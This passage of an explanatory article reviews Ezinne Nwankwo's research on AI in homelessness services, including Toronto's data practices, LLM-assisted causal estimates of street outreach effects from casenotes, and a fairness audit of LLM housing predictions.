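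Two participants published accounts of procurement sessions at the conference that appear to describe this event. Finamore (2025), writing in *EAAMO Reflections*, took notes for a group that reviewed a company's proposal to San Jose for an AI system that detects blight (run-down property). The group objected that the company gave too little detail about its reported "F1-score" of 85 per cent. An F1 score doesn't show how many errors are false alarms, which are the more serious mistake for a homeowner facing a fine. The group also wanted to know who would pay for errors and how residents could contest them. Owners of run-down homes often can't afford repairs, so detection could lead to mounting fines. One participant pointed out that Detroit had identified a lot of blight without reaching its goal for dealing with it.

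At a session on 7 November, organisers divided participants into vendors and buyers. Wang joined the vendors, who drafted principles for selling AI to local government (Wang, 2025, *EAAMO Reflections*). They said vendors should justify the need for a product, give realistic costs, measure its biases and explain who can see the data it collects. Buyers should be sceptical of a vendor's own figures and look into its past projects and lawsuits.

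Most of this is sensible, but one principle seems mistaken. The group wanted AI systems to improve people's lives "invisibly", interrupting them as little as possible. A resident who doesn't know a system exists cannot challenge its decisions, which was one of the main worries about the San Jose proposal. Wang says the principles need further discussion.

### What homelessness records leave out

Nwankwo, Goldkind, Elizabeth Matthews and Zhou also wrote *Mapping AI Scholarship Across The Homeless Services Pipeline*, a scoping review, or survey of existing research, that Nwankwo listed in 2025 as submitted for publication. An earlier survey, *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024), covered 57 papers. It found that developers often built algorithms from messy, biased public data, and that the algorithms focused on a client's risk while neglecting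 how a shortage of services can make people more vulnerable.

Moon and Guha then worked with two other researchers to study how the data is created. They spent three months with eight service providers in Toronto for *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025). They interviewed 31 staff members and observed 21 for about 60 hours, at the city's call centre, in shelters and with a street outreach team.

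Clients in Toronto answer the same questions repeatedly. Privacy rules stop shelters and outreach teams from seeing a client's history with other organisations, and the call centre repeats its main questions if a client rings again after 24 hours. Some repetition is useful, because a person who could walk easily yesterday may not be able to today. But it frustrates people who only want a bed for the night. One shelter worker recalled asking an upset white client about race and being told "I'm black". Staff record what clients tell them, out of respect. The database can therefore list one person under several races, which makes it harder to check a tool for racial bias.

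In another case, a client arrived at a shelter straight from hospital, looking weak and struggling on the stairs, but reported no medical problems. The worker recorded none, expecting a colleague to raise the subject again after getting to know the client. That was probably the right way to treat the client, but in a risk model's data the client would appear healthy.

Moon and colleagues conclude that changing and inconsistent records limit the validity of predictive models. They prefer Toronto's broader assessment, in which staff update a client's needs over time, check which documents the client still requires to apply for housing, and work out what support the client will need once housed. This supports Liu and colleagues' argument that designers must understand the institution behind the data, though the agreement is not fully independent because Guha co-wrote both papers.

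The Toronto findings are also a problem for the causal methods that Liu and colleagues recommend. Suppose staff give extra help to clients who look ill but whose files list them as healthy. If those clients then do badly, a researcher comparing them with people who really are healthy will conclude that the extra help did little or caused harm. This violates the assumption of unconfoundedness, because the staff acted on information that isn't in the file. Moon and colleagues studied one city and did not test any model, so they can't say how large such errors would be. But the case for either kind of tool is weak where intake forms are the only data.

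Toronto's outreach workers also write case notes after later meetings with a client, when the client may trust them enough to share information that isn't on the intake form. Nwankwo's studies with Breaking Ground rely on notes of this kind.

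## Measuring the effect of homeless outreach from casenotes, 2025 and 2026

New York City spends about $80 million a year on street outreach to homeless people, "to an unclear effect" (Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou, 2025, *Batch-Adaptive Annotations for Causal Inference with Complex-Embedded Outcomes*). In most of her 2025 and 2026 research, Nwankwo tries to measure that effect using records from Breaking Ground, the New York organisation in the scheduling study.

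Breaking Ground already reports how many clients it places in housing. But placements are rare and slow, and they depend on scarce apartments and on another agency that matches people to apartments. Outreach workers have more influence over earlier steps, such as getting a client to an appointment or finishing a housing application, and they often record these steps only in casenotes. An experienced worker can tell from a note what progress a client made, but the few hundred clients in the study have hundreds of thousands of notes in total. A large language model (LLM) can read all of them, but it makes some mistakes.

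Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou made a first attempt in *A Preliminary Study of Identifying Housing Outcomes from Casenotes Using Large Language Models*, a paper for a workshop on AI governance at the 2025 conference of AAAI, an AI research association. Their main paper on the subject is about which records experts should label when they can label only some. It began as a preprint in February 2025, and three workshops at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted it that October. AISTATS, a statistics and AI conference, published it in 2026. They have since extended it with a study of what outreach achieves.

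### Choosing which records to label

The method starts with a model's prediction for every client and uses expert labels to correct the predictions. Say an LLM gives heavily visited clients an average progress score of 1.5 and lightly visited clients 1.4, so outreach appears to add 0.1 points. Experts label a random sample of each group and find that the LLM's scores were too low by an average of 0.4 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. The corrected averages are 1.9 and 1.6, a difference of 0.3. If the average error had been the same for both groups, the difference would have stayed at 0.1.

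More formally, the estimated average outcome at service level z is the average, over all clients, of

μ(X) + 1[Z = z] × R × (Y − μ(X)) ÷ (e × π).

Here μ(X) is the predicted outcome at that level for a client with characteristics X, and Y is the expert's label. R is 1 if an expert labelled the client and 0 otherwise. As before, e is the propensity, now for level z, and π is the probability that an expert then labels the record. The second term corrects the prediction and is zero for clients without a label. Subtracting the result for low outreach from the result for high outreach gives the average treatment effect.

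Giving every record the same chance of a label would work, but it would waste some of the experts' time. For each kind of client and service level, the uncertainty of the final estimate includes the term σ² ÷ (e × π), where σ is the typical size of the prediction error. The expected number of labels is proportional to e × π. Putting a price λ on labels and minimising

σ² ÷ (e × π) + λ × e × π

gives the rule **π = c × σ ÷ e**, where the constant c is 1 ÷ √λ and depends on the budget.

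When c = 0.1, the chance of a label is 40 per cent (0.1 × 1 ÷ 0.25) for a client whose outcome is hard to predict (σ = 1) and who had only a 25 per cent chance of the service level they received. It is about 7 per cent for a client whose outcome is more predictable (σ = 0.5) and who had a 75 per cent chance of their service level. As in the cash-transfer study, clients who received an unlikely service level count for more in the estimate, so mistakes about them cause larger errors.

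Nobody knows σ or e at the start, so the labelling happens in two batches. In the experiments, 55 per cent of clients went into the first batch, where everyone had the same chance of a label. The researchers used that batch to estimate σ and e, then set the chances in the second batch to make up the difference. If the first-batch chance was 20 per cent, clients like the first one above would need a second-batch chance of

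(0.40 − 0.55 × 0.20) ÷ 0.45 = 64 per cent

to bring their overall chance to 40 per cent. For clients like the second, the same sum comes out negative, so the researchers would label none of them in the second batch. They adjust c to keep the total within budget.

The rule also simplifies the final calculation. Since π = c × σ ÷ e, the product e × π equals c × σ, and the propensity drops out of the weights. Nwankwo and colleagues therefore estimate the combined weight directly, which avoids multiplying two uncertain probabilities and dividing by the result. The version that did best in most of their tests uses "balancing weights", which make the groups similar in their recorded characteristics.

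### How many labels it saves

The researchers tested the method on real data with a known outcome, the best housing placement each of 471 Breaking Ground clients had reached by 2021, scored from 0 (still on the street) to 3 (permanent housing). They compared clients who had 1 or 2 outreach engagements in the first half of 2019 with clients who had 3 to 15. They then gave each method only some of the outcomes and checked how close its estimate came to the one from the full data.

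Their method needed 43 to 91 per cent fewer labels than random sampling to reach a confidence interval of the same width. The range covers two versions of the method, each with and without LLM predictions. In the conference version, *Batch-Adaptive Causal Annotations* (Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou, 2026), the headline example is that 90 chosen labels gave an interval as narrow as 361 random ones did, a reduction of 75 per cent.

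Active learning, a common machine-learning technique, usually labels the records a model is least sure about. Nwankwo and colleagues argue that this improves predictions but not necessarily estimates of causal effects, and they report beating it "across the board". In their own results on the outreach data, however, one active-learning method did better with small labelling budgets, where a charity would most want the help. With labels for 10 per cent of clients, its mean squared error was 0.017, compared with 0.046 for balancing weights. It was also ahead at 20 per cent, and fell behind only from 30 per cent upwards.

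The method also did about as well as random sampling on the real data when the researchers treated outreach as a continuous quantity, the number of engagements, instead of splitting clients into two groups. On simulated data, it had clearly done better than random sampling. The researchers attribute the difference to σ and the propensities being much harder to estimate from noisy client records, which seems right and would apply to many other charities.

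The budget counts every label equally, but a client with 200 engagements has far more notes to read than a client with two. If the rule often picks clients with many engagements, a 75 per cent saving in labels could be a much smaller saving in hours.

### A scale for progress towards housing

The extended paper focuses on outcomes that outreach workers can influence, partly for a mathematical reason. If outreach raises the number of clients who complete a housing application from 20 to 40 in every 100, and half of completed applications lead to a placement regardless of how much outreach the client had, then outreach adds 0.5 × 20 = 10 placements per 100 clients. A researcher could calculate this from the applications and the conversion rate, without the extra noise from who happened to get an apartment. The researchers acknowledge that earlier steps, such as showing interest in housing,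 may not fit this model exactly.

With outreach staff, they developed a scale for scoring each casenote:

| Score | What the casenote records |
|---|---|
| −1 | A setback, such as a relapse |
| 0 to 0.25 | No progress, or a failed call or text |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Anything from a brief conversation to help with an immediate need |
| 2 | Concrete plans for an appointment or service |
| 2.5 | Completed paperwork |
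| 3 | A completed appointment |
| 3.5 | A notable improvement in the client's condition |
| 4 | A new housing placement |

Twelve master's students in social work labelled some of the notes, and the team reconciled their answers. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, on these labels and used it to score the rest of the notes.

The models they tried without fine-tuning missed a lot of progress. On 80 test notes that the students had scored 2 or higher, the original Gemma model's scores were too low by 0.92 points on average. Those of Qwen3-235B, a model about twenty times as large, were too low by 0.78. On the 299 notes with lower scores, both models were off by about 0.1. If outreach leads to more completed appointments but the model scores many of them as mere conversations, the measured effect will be too small. Fine-tuning reduced the underestimate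 on high-progress notes to 0.33 points.

### What more outreach achieved

The researchers assigned each client the highest score they reached from July 2019 through December 2020. They compared three groups based on engagements in the first half of 2019: 98 clients had one or two, 312 had 3 to 15, and 387 had 16 or more. The table shows the estimated gain in points from moving a client into the highest group, with 90 per cent confidence intervals.

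| Estimator | From 1–2 engagements to 16 or more | From 3–15 engagements to 16 or more |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-adjusted | 0.295 (0.177 to 0.413) | 0.049 (−0.063 to 0.160) |
| LLM-adjusted, with correction for selection | 0.178 (−0.117 to 0.473) | 0.008 (−0.152 to 0.168) |
| Balancing weights | 0.284 (0.137 to 0.432) | 0.114 (0.006 to 0.221) |

Two of the three estimators give a gain of about 0.3 points from low to high outreach. With the first estimator, the average best score is 1.9 in the lowest group, 2.2 in the middle one and 2.25 in the highest, so nearly all of the gain comes between the lowest and middle groups. The interval for one estimate of the gain from middle to high outreach just excludes zero, but it would include zero at the more usual 95 per cent level.

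An average gain of 0.3 points could mean that 15 of every 100 clients went from making plans to having a home, or that 60 of every 100 moved up by half a point. Both would produce the same average, though they would be very different results for Breaking Ground.

The estimator that corrects for selection deserves more weight than an outlier normally would, because it adjusts for the fact that an LLM can read only the notes from the level of outreach a client actually received. The paper acknowledges that the simpler LLM-adjusted estimator may not converge to the true effect even with unlimited data. The correction makes the estimate much noisier, and its interval, from −0.117 to 0.473, includes both zero and effects larger than the other estimates. The evidence for some benefit is reasonable, but it depends on the choice of method.

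All three estimators also assume unconfoundedness, meaning that the records leave out nothing important. The researchers adjust for earlier contacts, past placements, refusals of service and whether the notes mention a housing application, among other things, but accept that this may not be enough. Clients on Breaking Ground's caseload see a worker at least three times a month, or at least 18 times in six months, which would put them in the highest engagement group. If workers tend to take on people who already seem ready for housing, those clients would have done better anyway.

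The study's measure of progress could bias the result in either direction. A client who sees workers more often will probably have more notes, and so more chances to get a high score. If someone gets an apartment with a cousin's help, the notes may not record it. Both would make outreach look more effective than it is. But the fine-tuned model that scores the notes still under-records high progress, which could hide some of the benefit.

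Nobody had labelled the full set of notes by hand, so the researchers also used the fine-tuned model's scores in place of expert labels when they repeated their label-saving test on progress scores. The original model's scores served as the easily obtained alternative. This is a fair test of whether the sampling method can recover the answer it would get from all the scores, but it can't show whether that answer is right. For one estimator, the confidence intervals missed that answer too often when the budget was 30 per cent or less.

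Nwankwo and colleagues conclude that reaching more people may be a better use of money than visiting the same people more often. The flat result above the middle level supports the claim that extra visits to the same people add little. But every client in the comparison had at least one engagement, so the study has no direct evidence on the effect of approaching someone new. A safer recommendation would be to shift some visits from the most visited clients to those who get only one or two, and to see whether the less visited clients make more progress.

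### Auditing an LLM for fairness

An agency might also want an LLM to use casenotes to predict who will end up in housing. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, April 2026) examined whether such predictions are less accurate for some groups than for others. Xiao Qi Lee, the first author, did the work as an undergraduate. The data covered the same number of Breaking Ground clients, 471, and the same four levels of housing placement.

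Their main measure was equality of opportunity. A model satisfies it if, among people who really reach a given outcome, it identifies the same proportion in every group. For outcome c and group g, the gap is

|P(Ŷ = c | Y = c, A = g) − P(Ŷ = c | Y = c)|,

where Ŷ is the prediction, Y the true outcome and A the client's group. If the model recognises 80 per cent of all clients who reach permanent housing but only 60 per cent of the women who do, the gap for women is 0.2. Lee and colleagues calculated these gaps by race and gender.

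They compared versions of Meta's Llama model with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The random forest used only the structured records, while some Llama versions also received an LLM's summary of the client's earlier casenotes. "70B" means the model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |
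| 70B, not fine-tuned | 23.2% | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| 70B, not fine-tuned, with summaries | 30.8% | 0.039 | 0.109 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| 70B, fine-tuned, with summaries | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 70B, fine-tuned, with summaries and a cue about past housing | 68.6% | 0.060 | 0.470 |

The model with the smallest mean gap was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It treated the groups similarly because it predicted poorly for all of them, so the gap means little without the accuracy. Among the more accurate models, the fine-tuned one with summaries looks best. Its accuracy was 1.6 percentage points lower than that of the version without summaries, but its mean gap was less than a third as large.

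Lee and colleagues have too little evidence for their conclusion that an agency can "safely" use casenote summaries in this way. They kept 15 per cent of the data for testing, about 71 people. Men outnumbered women by roughly four to one, so the test set probably had about 14 women, or three or four for each outcome on average. Changing the prediction for one woman could move a rate for women by 25 points or more. The 1.6-point difference in accuracy amounts to about one client, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

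Other results in the table are also a reason for caution. Without fine-tuning, summaries more than tripled the 70B model's mean gap. When the researchers told the fine-tuned model that the most predictive feature was the client's best housing placement before 2019, the largest gap rose from 0.097 to 0.470 and accuracy did not improve. This small change to the prompt, which an agency might easily make, removed most of the apparent improvement. The researchers suggest as an explanation that past placements reflect unequal access to housing.

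Equality of opportunity also judges predictions against the recorded outcomes. If landlords turned away Black clients in the past, a model that correctly predicted all those refusals would have no gap. When the researchers asked the LLMs to explain their predictions, the explanations did not mention race or gender, but they may have left out factors that influenced the predictions.

Lee and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to longer or more narrative notes, since Breaking Ground's notes were short and heavily redacted. The results justify a larger test of summaries, with repeated splits of the data and enough women in each split. Even a fair and accurate model would predict only who is likely to get housing, which Liu and colleagues argued is different from knowing whom a visit would help.

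### Candidacy and present position

Nwankwo became a doctoral candidate in September 2025 and has been preparing another paper with Coston, *Counterfactual Evaluation under Outcome Measurement Error*. During the 2025–26 academic year, Nwankwo was looking for a postdoctoral position, or an industry job as a research scientist or data scientist in responsible AI, starting in autumn 2026.

The April 2026 audit lists Nwankwo's affiliation as Berkeley, and in June 2026 Nwankwo was still a final-year PhD candidate on the job market, according to Nwankwo's website. No later dated information is available on whether Nwankwo has finished the doctorate or taken a post. A different Ezinne Nwankwo, a public health researcher with a doctorate from UCLA, held a postdoctoral position at the University of Southern California in 2025–26, according to the USC Equity Research Institute's *ERI Waverley Street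 Foundation Postdoctoral Scholar 2025-2026*.
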